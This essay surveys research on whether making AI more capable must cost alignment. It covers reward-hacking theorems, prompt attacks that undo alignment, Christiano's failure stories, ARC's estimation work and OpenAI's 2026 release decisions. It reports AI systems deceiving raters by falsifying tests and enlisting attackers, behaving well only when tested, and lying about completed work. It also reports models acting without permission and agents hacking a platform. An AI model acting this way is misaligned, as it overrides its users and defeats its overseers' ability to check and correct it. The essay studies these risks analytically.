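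Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies more information about what people want than is practical. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. If real systems meet these conditions, developers who rely on fixed, outcome-based objectives will eventually face a trade-off between capability and alignment.

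The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score an agent's actions directly, such as imitating people. Developers could in principle use such objectives, but Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence depends on rewarding outcomes. For example, nobody can show an agent how to cure cancer, but a designer can reward it for finding a cure. This is a serious argument that the alternatives would be less useful, though it doesn't prove that all of them would be.

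### When is it safe to maximise a stand-in?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for objectives that are safe to maximise even though they differ from what people want. They call the objective a system receives a "proxy", and call a proxy unhackable if raising its score can never lower the true score.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a given room or doesn't. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both of the other rooms.

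Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first gets a higher proxy score (1 against 0.9), but the second is worth more to the owner (1.9 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. If a system can choose among all possible policies, an unhackable proxy either ranks them exactly as the true objective does or is useless because the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score. This remains true even if we ignore policies with low proxy scores. But if the system has only a finite set of policies to choose from, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor an exact copy of the true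 ranking.

This has the same form as "sometimes costs", because every imperfect proxy ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round. Training might never lead from the better policy in that pair to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would almost never find the better policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that developers have usually been able to avoid hacking in practice.

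*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a more reassuring result by using a looser definition of hackability from Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies correlated with the true objective. Such a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than a reference policy. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, its method of repairing a proxy prevents this. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the better proxy always cleans at least two rooms, so it can't do worse than a reference robot that cleans only one. The strict theorem is still correct, but it rules out a stronger guarantee than most developers need.

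### Prompts that undo alignment

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about models that people try to trick. They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part, P₋, before anyone has entered a prompt. Alignment training makes α very small. But a prompt that resembles the badly behaved part's writing is evidence that the model should continue in that style, so each such sentence increases its weight. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's behaviour within ε of the badly behaved part's, with a length in sentences of:

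(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. Suppose β is 10, which is within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for some of Meta's LLaMA models, and ε is 0.1. Then about 2.2 sentences are enough if α is one in a hundred million, and about 3.1 if α is one in a trillion. Making the bad behaviour 10,000 times less likely therefore raises the number of sentences needed by only about one.

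The theorem assumes that the two parts are sufficiently different and that the badly behaved part stays bad after any prompt. It covers models whose parameters no longer change. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they trained a separate model to stand in for the badly behaved part. Prompts written by this stand-in made a model trained with RLHF misbehave, roughly as the theory predicted.

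Capability doesn't appear in this theorem, so it applies to weak and strong models alike and doesn't imply that a better-aligned model has to be less useful. It also doesn't cover behaviour that training has removed completely, because α is then zero. The defences, however, could make a model less useful. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of prompts could protect a model in theory, but a model that accepted only two sentences would be useless for most work.

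*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) does connect alignment with usefulness. It studies steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push it toward better behaviour. Under the paper's assumptions, steering can guarantee alignment but always makes the model less helpful. Alignment rises in proportion to the strength of the steering, while the loss of helpfulness rises with its square. If a strength of 1 gains 10 points of alignment and loses 1 point of helpfulness, a strength of 5 gains 50 and loses 25. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable with this method, but for a small correction it may be well within the tolerance.

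### Claims that go beyond their proofs

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) says researchers have observed that fine-tuning a model for a particular task "inevitably compromises safety". Observations can't establish that the compromise is inevitable, and the paper's theory describes the limits of only two fine-tuning strategies, so it leaves open what other strategies might achieve.

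In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to have five independent proofs that safe and highly capable AI faces fundamental barriers. One is that safe policies have "measure zero", which roughly means that a policy chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. But developers don't choose policies at random, and a set of measure zero can still have members. The diagonal of a square, for example, has no area, yet it contains infinitely many points and is easy to draw. Yao also argues that training changes that increase capability and those that increase safety "generally" point in opposite directions, but even if that is right, it allows for exceptions, and a developer needs only one.

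*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can permanently certify that a general system is aligned if the system keeps modifying itself, though someone could check it at a single moment. If the result holds, developers who want a permanent certificate would have to build a narrower system, which is a real trade-off between generality and proof. But a system that nobody can certify might still be aligned.

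### The angle between safety and capability

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) doesn't assume that there is a trade-off. In Young's theory, the size of the tax depends on an angle that researchers would have to measure.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which we can think of as positions in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving in one direction in this space makes the model safer, and that moving in another makes it more capable at some task. The angle between the two directions is α. (This has nothing to do with the α in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.) Alignment training can move the model by a distance of at most *B*. If capability changes by Δ*C*, the largest possible gain in safety, Δ*S*, is:

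Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos² α. The rate is 0% when the directions are at right angles and 100% when they lie on the same line. The table gives the results for a distance of 10.

| Angle | Tax rate | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Change in capability if the developer maximises safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0 | +10 |
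| 60° | 25% | 8.7 | +5 |
| 90° | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 120° | 25% | 8.7 | −5 |
| 180° | 100% | 0 | −10 |

At an angle of 0°, which Young describes as a linear and unavoidable trade-off, the formula becomes Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so safety and capability rise together. The one-for-one trade-off is at 180°, where the formula becomes Δ*S* = −Δ*C*. The tax rate is the same in both cases because squaring the cosine removes the minus sign. A high rate therefore means that a developer can't easily change safety and capability separately. We also need the sign of the cosine to know whether making the model safer would reduce or increase its capability. Young does derive a negative tax elsewhere in the paper, for cases where a capability improvement also moves the model toward safety.

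If the theory is right, a developer can make a small safety improvement without losing capability whenever the tax rate is below 100%. When there are several capabilities to protect, the rate depends on how much of the safety direction lies in the space that the capability directions span. It can reach 100% even if no single capability has a high rate.

The theory fits many earlier findings. For example, some methods preserve reasoning by removing the part of each training step that would affect it, and safety training reduces some abilities more than others. But Young doesn't count these findings as evidence for the theory, because they would fit any model in which an adjustable quantity sets the trade-off anywhere from full to none.

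Young proposes a stricter test, which is to measure the angles before any alignment training and use them to predict which abilities will suffer. The theory also predicts what happens as models grow:

tax rate = part that remains + part due to crowding

Crowding occurs because a model has to fit many unrelated abilities into a limited number of dimensions, so some of their directions overlap with safety by accident. If the directions are random, the overlap from crowding is roughly the number of unrelated abilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 50 abilities, it is 5% in 1,000 dimensions and 0.5% in 10,000. If the number of abilities also grows tenfold, it stays at 5%.

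The other part comes from the tasks themselves, so making models larger would not remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and emotions as manipulation. Young suggests measuring the tax rate for each ability in models of different sizes. If the rate keeps falling as models grow, the overlap was accidental, and if it levels off, the overlap is probably part of the task.

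Even a clear result would be limited in scope. The theory assumes that directions in the model's internal space capture safety and capability well, and it describes only small changes to an existing model. It covers average behaviour, not deliberate searches for prompts that break the model's alignment. It also takes the safety direction as given, so researchers who choose a direction that tracks refusals will learn only how much refusing reduces capability.

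## Testing the arguments that a trade-off can always be avoided

Listing models that avoided a trade-off can't show that developers can always avoid one. An optimist could instead offer a general method that turns any way of training a capable system into a way of training an aligned system that is about as capable and costs little more. If the method provably worked, nobody would have to wait for test results on every future model.

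The claim "never has to cost" does not require a recipe, meaning a single alignment method that suits every training procedure. Let *p* be a way of training a capable system, *m* an alignment method, and OK(*p*, *m*) the statement that adding *m* to *p* produces an aligned system with little sacrifice. The claim that every training procedure has some suitable method is ∀*p* ∃*m* OK(*p*, *m*), while the claim that a single method suits them all is ∃*m* ∀*p* OK(*p*, *m*). The first can be true when the second is false, just as every lock can have a key without any one key opening them all. A recipe is therefore harder to find, but more useful, since a developer who knows only that some method exists still has to look for it.

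### Christiano's search for a recipe

Paul Christiano has spent years looking for a recipe of this kind. As his 2021 essay *My research methodology* explains, he starts with an "unaligned benchmark", a simple training algorithm that might produce a very capable AI but not an aligned one. He then tries to design an aligned competitor that is nearly as efficient.

He wants to prevent egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, and to get a system that does at least roughly what its developers want. This goal is narrower than alignment in general, so even if he succeeded, some capability gains might still cause small losses of alignment.

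Most alignment methods rely on facts about neural networks that researchers don't yet know, such as how larger networks will behave in new situations. Christiano wants an algorithm that works however those facts turn out, so he designs for the worst plausible case:

1. He proposes an algorithm.
2. He looks for any plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned AI or can't compete with the benchmark.
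3. If he finds one, he adds details to see whether the story contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story holds up, he changes the algorithm or replaces it. If he can't find a story, he specifies the algorithm more precisely, which makes its weaknesses easier to see, and tries again.

Christiano's method is much like the alternation between proof and counterexample that Shimi borrowed from computer science. Christiano would also count it as a success if his failure stories led to a general explanation of why alignment is impossible. He can work quickly this way because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will usually behave.

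### One failure story through three proposals

One of his benchmarks is an AI that watches the world through cameras and controls machines. Its developers train it to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly.

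In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people who rate the videos. Suppose they ask it to design a computing cluster. It chooses settings with security holes no human would recognise, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. With the attacker's help, it falsifies the cluster's performance tests. People see excellent results and give the plan a high rating. Christiano isn't sure that this would ever happen, but he sees nothing impossible in it, so he rejects plain human feedback as a solution that works even in the worst case.

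An obvious fix is to give the human raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. Christiano has a failure story for this too. The AI learns how the world works by searching through a vast number of possible physical models, and the one it settles on also predicts things the cameras can't see, such as what code a computer is running. The search is too complicated to divide into pieces that assistants could check. The developers in this story therefore face the trade-off that Christiano is trying to avoid. They can refuse to use the model because they can't check it, which makes their system less capable than its competitors, or they can use it and accept that the AI might again find a plan that fools the cameras.

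Christiano next proposed searching only for models of the world that people can understand, with help if necessary, and choosing one that looks plausible to them and lets them predict the videos. He then imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom. It can read the video data directly off its simulation, so it never has to learn how atoms relate to things people care about, such as whether someone is tampering with a camera. Adding that information would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions.

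This story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano repaired it by supposing that the AI uses concepts that are simpler than ours or very different from them, instead of modeling every atom. He concluded that this could probably happen, and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

### Why "no failure story" is weaker than proof

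Christiano guessed, mostly from intuition, that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible way it would lead to egregious misalignment. He has found that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. Much of modern machine learning also consists of simple algorithms that looked good on paper and worked well at large scale, so an alignment method might do the same.

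Christiano also feels that a competent designer should be able to prevent egregious misalignment. If opening a compressed file lets a stranger record everything you type, somebody has made an avoidable mistake in the software. One reader objected that this makes the problem sound too easy, because we should expect egregious misalignment by default and nobody can yet write down a design that avoids it. Another pointed out that most imaginable bridges would fall down, yet real bridges rarely do. The reply was that engineers, unlike alignment researchers, can at least sketch a bridge that would stay up. Christiano himself names feasibility as one of his biggest concerns.

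Even if Christiano found such a strategy, he wouldn't expect to have a proof that it was safe. At best, he would have convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw. Those attempts would cover only the flaws that people thought to look for, while a proof would cover every case that met its assumptions. The systems that most worry him would be better at finding flaws than the people who had looked for them, so they might find one that those people missed.

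The search also depends on what counts as plausible. Christiano accepts a story until someone shows that it can't be true. An algorithm that survives this test is more impressive, but he may also reject algorithms that would work well in practice. Even if every proposal failed his test, developers might still be able to avoid a trade-off in all the systems they build.

The cost would be uncertain too. Christiano notes that a theoretical argument might limit the extra expense of alignment without showing whether the aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the unaligned one, an alignment tax of 1% or 10,000%. Developers would have to measure the cost, and he expects this and the other practical work to take far more effort than the theory.

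### The disagreement with MIRI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have long disagreed with Christiano about which kind of AI to try to align. Jessica Taylor, who examined the intuitions behind each side's position, describes the choice as one between "messy" and "principled" AI. Developers find a messy AI by automated search, as when they train a neural network. A principled AI would be based on a theory of good reasoning, similar to probability theory.

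Both sides think that an AI chosen at random from all possible AIs would probably have values very different from ours. They also agree that very capable systems tend to seek resources and deceive their operators by default, and that fixing failures one at a time rarely removes their cause.

The MIRI researchers argue that people can't expect an AI to be aligned unless they understand how it thinks. If a developer trains a network to guess which mathematical statements are true, it may guess well, but this would only hide the fact that the developer doesn't know how anyone should reason about mathematics they haven't worked out. With a good theory of intelligence, a developer could build a system whose every step follows from principles people understand, and could then explain why it should be aligned.

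Christiano thinks alignment researchers are too few to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, so they need to be able to align whatever kind turns out to work best. His strategy is to ask why an unaligned system is capable and then look for an aligned one that is capable for the same reason. If the unaligned system is capable because its developers searched for a network that scores well on useful tasks, researchers should try searching for one that scores well on both usefulness and alignment. If that can't work, he wants to know exactly why.

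Taylor suspects that if Christiano's approach fails, it will be because finding one good AI system is much easier than turning arbitrary unaligned systems into aligned ones. She notes that the second task contains a hidden universal quantifier. MIRI's researchers need only one design that works, provided it is capable enough to matter, while Christiano's method has to work for whatever design other developers produce. MIRI could therefore succeed without showing that the trade-off is always avoidable. Taylor still thinks Christiano's approach is worth trying, because if researchers could state an obstacle clearly, they would learn which part of their goal to relax.

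Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety and philosophy, was more pessimistic than either side. In a comment on Taylor's account, he wrote that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible minds, so researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build one. He instead expected aligned systems to take much more time and money for a variety of messy reasons, such as being more complicated and therefore harder to design, maintain and protect from attack. He also thought any result about what people can't build would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

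If Dai is right about impossibility results, pessimists will probably never prove that every approach involves a trade-off. But the lack of a proof shouldn't reassure optimists much, because alignment could still require a trade-off in practice. Dai is confident that efficient aligned systems exist, but this is a claim about possible minds, like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and developers would still need to work out how to find one.

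### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is now working case by case on a universal conjecture about predicting what a neural network will do. ARC hopes such predictions will help developers train networks that almost never cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer has a program that can recognise catastrophic outputs. To train a model to avoid them, the developer needs to estimate how often they occur. The usual way is to run the model on randomly chosen inputs, but this is impractical if catastrophes are rare enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. The developer would need about a billion billion random inputs to estimate its probability this way. A developer who understood this structure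 could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC conjectures that understanding a network's structure is always at least as good as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle, which in simplified form has three layers:

- For every architecture, or basic design of a network, there is an estimator.
- For every network with that architecture, there is a short explanation of the network's structure.
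- For every level of precision, the estimator can use the explanation to predict the network's average output about as quickly and accurately as random sampling could.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which means that its estimate is derived from the network's structure, without ever assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs, keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, and give an average of about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator would need that explanation to give an estimate of 1.

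This avoids the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, which Hume questioned. A deceptive model might behave well on every input its developers try, and if they relied on that sample, they would conclude that the model is safe.

ARC had to revise its first version of the principle because an explanation could have satisfied it by stating the network's average output, without describing any structure. The current version requires the estimator to do well on average across randomly chosen questions about the network. But ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet precise enough to prove or refute completely.

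### Which cases ARC has solved

ARC's solved cases involve random problems, including untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports results on several such mathematical problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, with Christiano as a senior author) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made up of layers of units. An MLP's width is the number of units in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

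| Case | How ARC's methods compare with sampling |
|---|---|
| Wide random MLPs with a fixed depth | Better, with a proof for some networks and experiments on others |
| The region where many random half-spaces overlap | Roughly equal or better |
| The number of solutions to a random logic puzzle of a standard type (3-SAT) | Roughly equal or better |
| The permanent, a kind of sum of products, of a random table of zeros and ones | Worse |
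| Random MLPs that are very deep or narrow | Unsolved |
| Two-layer MLPs with a trained second layer | Partly solved, as of 2025 |
| Trained networks in general | Unsolved |

For random MLPs, ARC's method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network. The simplest version tracks averages and overall spread. More precise versions add the relationships between pairs of units, then between groups of three or more.

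Wu and colleagues proved that, at high enough precision, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor of about *n* for networks of width *n* whose units apply polynomial functions. They also tested networks of width 256 with a more common type of unit. The method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling on networks with four hidden layers, but its most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight.

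The method was especially good at estimating rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect the reason is that their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a network is no longer random once training changes it.

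*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the research, compares the result to the first part of a proof by induction. Such a proof establishes a claim for every case by showing that it holds in the first case and that whenever it holds in one case, it also holds in the next. Every network starts out random, so random networks are ARC's first case, or at least part of it. The second part would be a way to update the explanation after each training step so that the estimates stay accurate. ARC has ideas for this but expects it to be much harder.

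Until ARC has that second part, we can learn little from its results about the systems in this debate. A random network has no skills and isn't trying to do anything, so it has neither capability nor alignment to trade off. Michael Winer of ARC writes, in an overview he stresses is only his own view, that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He says continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

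The principle could be proved without going through architectures one by one if it were proved for a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program, including any neural network. ARC points out that an estimator for such a machine, with a limit on how long each program may run, could be adapted to every architecture. However, this single case is as hard as all the others combined.

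There are also reasons to doubt the principle. Wu and colleagues call a broad version of it "bold", because it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Winer mentions that most cryptographers believe a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code except what it does with each input. If a network were scrambled like this, studying it after training would be useless. ARC's answer is to watch the network throughout training and record its structure as it forms.

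Watching a network this way costs money. ARC thinks finding the explanation might take as much time as training the network, which it describes as an alignment tax of 100% and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Developers might disagree, since Leike worried that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. A tax on training is easier to spread over many customers than a tax on performance, but it would still give a developer a reason to skip the work. Proving the principle would therefore not prove that alignment is free.

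To align a system, developers would also need to handle real-world inputs, which don't follow a neat mathematical formula, and define what they want the system to do. Winer considers defining this the most neglected part of ARC's plan.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

Other optimists rely more on methods that developers already use. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the 2024 post that challenged zero as the lowest possible tax, begins with a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers who had received grants. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

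One reader objected that both statements were too extreme for many people to agree with. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and two goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can ever pursue both. A researcher who thinks alignment nearly always reduces capability could therefore disagree with the second statement over a single exception. The survey shows that most of these researchers reject the claim that the two goals always conflict, but it does not show that they think conflict can always be avoided.

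The post's main example of a negative tax is RLHF, which developers adopted widely. People dispute how much of its benefit came from alignment, as with GPT-4 and its base model. But even if we accept the example fully, it can't support a claim about every future system, because the post says RLHF probably won't keep working as systems become more capable.

Another example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that did about four times as well as an earlier model on a difficult test of resistance to harmful requests. The post attributes this to process supervision, in which developers reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 this way. So o1 may show that one model can be both more capable and safer than another, but it is weak evidence about which technique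 was responsible.

The post's most ambitious suggestion is to build concern for other people's interests into an AI's basic design. Such a system might be both safer and better at working with people. A critic replied that an agent must become worse at achieving its own goal if it also has to serve someone else's. The answer was that a designer could make other people's goals part of the agent's own. That would remove the conflict, but nobody has yet shown how to do it in a highly capable system.

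These examples support the existential claim that at least one alignment technique makes at least some systems more capable. They don't show that every system has such a technique, or that the same techniques will work on more capable systems.

A negative tax doesn't even remove the trade-off in the systems where it occurs. Suppose a developer can build a model that solves 70 tasks and does as intended in 98 of 100 situations, or one that solves 80 and does as intended in 90. A new technique lets the developer choose between 80 tasks with 98 situations and 88 tasks with 92. The first new option beats each old one on one measure and matches it on the other, but the developer still has to choose between more capability and more alignment. *The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts this and claims only that some techniques can improve the whole range of choices.

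A commenter raised a more serious problem, which is that alignment work can make AI more useful while dangerous AI remains easier to build than safe AI. Suppose that, without any alignment research, people would need ten years to build a dangerous AI powerful enough to transform society, and 15 to build a safe one. Alignment research produces techniques that also make AI more capable, and the times fall to seven and 11 years. The research has had a negative tax in the sense that it made AI more useful, and it has brought safe AI four years closer. But dangerous AI still arrives four years before safe AI, and three years sooner than it would have without the research.

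In reply, the post's defenders agreed that a capability gain from alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. They said they hoped for techniques so useful that even a company with no interest in safety would have to adopt them, and powerful enough to steer development toward safe systems. RLHF meets the first condition fairly well, but according to the post, it probably won't meet the second.

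## How plausible the no-trade-off claim is, and how much evidence a decision needs

Nobody has proved in general that capability gains never reduce alignment, or that they always do. Developers still have to decide what to build and release, so they need some idea of how likely each claim is and how much doubt they can accept.

### Why broad claims are less plausible

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against generalising about all possible minds. He argued that a claim about every mind that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument for a billion yes-or-no design choices, and adds that a claim about at least one mind has just as many chances to be true.

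In the trade-off debate, the claim most likely to be true is that capability gains sometimes reduce alignment, because one case is enough to make it true. The claims that they never do or always do are much more likely to be false.

The claim that capability gains never *have* to reduce alignment is harder to judge. It covers every increase in capability, but it is true if each increase can be reached by at least one route that preserves alignment. Suppose each route has an independent 10% chance of preserving alignment. If an increase has 30 possible routes, there is a 96% chance that at least one works, but only a 27% chance that 30 different increases all have a working route. With 60 routes to each increase, the chance that all 30 have one rises to 95%. The claim can therefore be plausible despite covering every increase, if there are enough routes to each, although developers would still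 have to find the ones that work.

We can't tell how likely a claim is to be false just from the number of cases it covers. Infinitely many whole numbers end in 0, and all of them are divisible by 5 for the same reason. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when we know of no single reason that would make the claim true in every case. The trade-off debate also covers far fewer cases than his argument does, since it is mostly about the systems that developers will build while trying to keep them aligned.

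### The chance that 30 increases are all harmless

Even a modest number of cases can make a universal claim unlikely. A developer that makes four capability increases a year will make 30 in seven and a half years. If each has a 95% chance of leaving alignment intact, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 30 leave it intact is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

| Chance that each increase is harmless | All of 10 | All of 30 | All of 100 |
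|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To be 95% confident that all 30 will be harmless, we would need to be about 99.8% confident in each one. Few people could claim to be that confident about even the next model.

But the increases probably aren't independent, because a developer reuses its methods. At one extreme, a single alignment method either works on all 30 increases or fails on all of them. If it has a 95% chance of working, each increase still has a 95% chance of being harmless, and so does the whole series. For a less extreme case, suppose we are 60% confident that the method always works, and think that if it doesn't, each increase independently has an 87.5% chance of being harmless. Each increase then has a 95% chance of being harmless overall, and there is a 61% chance that all 30 are.

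A shared cause can also make the universal claim less likely. Suppose we are sure that current methods will fail at one of the next 20 capability increases, and each is equally likely to be the one. If only that increase reduces alignment, then each increase has a 95% chance of being harmless, but there is no chance that all 20 are.

A general mechanism would therefore make the no-trade-off claim more plausible. If Christiano found his recipe and someone proved that it worked for every training procedure, the claim would depend only on the proof being correct and real systems meeting its assumptions, instead of on 30 separate results turning out well by luck. Without such a mechanism, anyone highly confident in the universal claim has to explain why all those results should turn out well.

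### What follows if the strict claim is false

If the claim that capability gains never reduce alignment is false, then at least one gain reduces alignment. We can't infer from this how large the loss is, how often losses happen, or whether developers could have avoided it.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

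If GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI presumably intended, it is a counterexample to the claim that capability gains never reduce alignment. But OpenAI didn't blame its alignment problems on capability in general or on the underlying model, which it hoped to reuse for further reinforcement learning. The later GPT-6.2 Astra mostly matched GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, except that its reports were less complete.

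The same arithmetic applies to the pessimistic claim that every capability increase reduces alignment. If each of the 30 increases had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would is only about 4%. Pessimists therefore need a general mechanism to support their claim, just as optimists do. Someone who rejects both universal claims can still expect frequent losses of alignment, or a single disastrous one.

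### Who has the burden of proof?

The burden of proof in an argument usually falls on whoever makes the claim, though people often try to settle such disagreements by saying that the other side has it. Someone who claims that capability gains never reduce alignment, or that they always do, has to support that claim. Critics can doubt the "never" claim without producing a counterexample.

This rule is less useful for decisions, because a developer has to do something even if neither side has proved its claim. Another rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took this position in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), proposing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

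This rule is reasonable because a developer can usually make up for an unnecessary delay but may not be able to recall a system that has escaped its control. The developer also has most of the information and receives much of the profit, while other people share the harm.

The main objection is that waiting can also do harm. It delays useful products and research, and a cautious developer may fall behind a careless one. Altman and Brockman want shared standards partly for this reason, and write that OpenAI's decision to pause training in September came "at a real competitive cost".

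Their proposal also depends on developers agreeing about when a model has reached a threshold. They favour using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. In an earlier essay, Pachocki called on developers to agree on how monitoring would need to improve before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

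A third view is that neither side has a special burden of proof. We should estimate the chance of a loss, compare what we would gain and lose, and act on the result. This works best when people roughly agree on the probabilities. When they don't, they still need a rule for what to do until better evidence arrives. If an action can't be undone, the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to go ahead.

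### When 5% doubt is acceptable

Suppose a company is 95% confident that a new model is aligned enough for its work. It could have the model draft customer replies for employees to check before sending. It could also let the model run its computer network without supervision. For simplicity, assume the company gains a fixed amount if the model is aligned enough and loses a fixed amount if it isn't.

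| Use | Gain if aligned enough | Loss if not | Average result with 5% doubt | Highest acceptable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies that employees check | $1 million | $4 million | Gain of $0.75 million | 20% |
| Running the network unsupervised | $10 million | $990 million | Loss of $40 million | 1% |

If *G* is the gain and *L* is the loss, the company should go ahead when its doubt is below:

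*G* / (*G* + *L*)

The model and the evidence are the same in both rows, but the company can reasonably use the model to draft replies while refusing to let it run the network.

More testing could change the second decision. If a test catches 90% of models that aren't aligned enough and never rejects one that is, passing it lowers the company's doubt from 5% to about 0.5%. That would be enough to let the model run the network. A second such test with an independent chance of catching the problem would lower the doubt to about 0.05%. But if the models that wrongly passed the first test did so because they recognised it as a test, they might recognise the second one too, and the doubt would stay at about 0.5%.

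OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2026. The month before, its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the company's highest risk level for hacking skills. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to establish "more evidence of alignment" but continued with smaller training runs and tests, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The smaller runs were less risky and could also supply some of the missing evidence.

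The risk level matters because a system can be dangerous before anyone releases it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for systems with "High" capability, which could increase existing risks of severe harm. Systems with "Critical" capability, which could create new risks of severe harm, also require safeguards during development.

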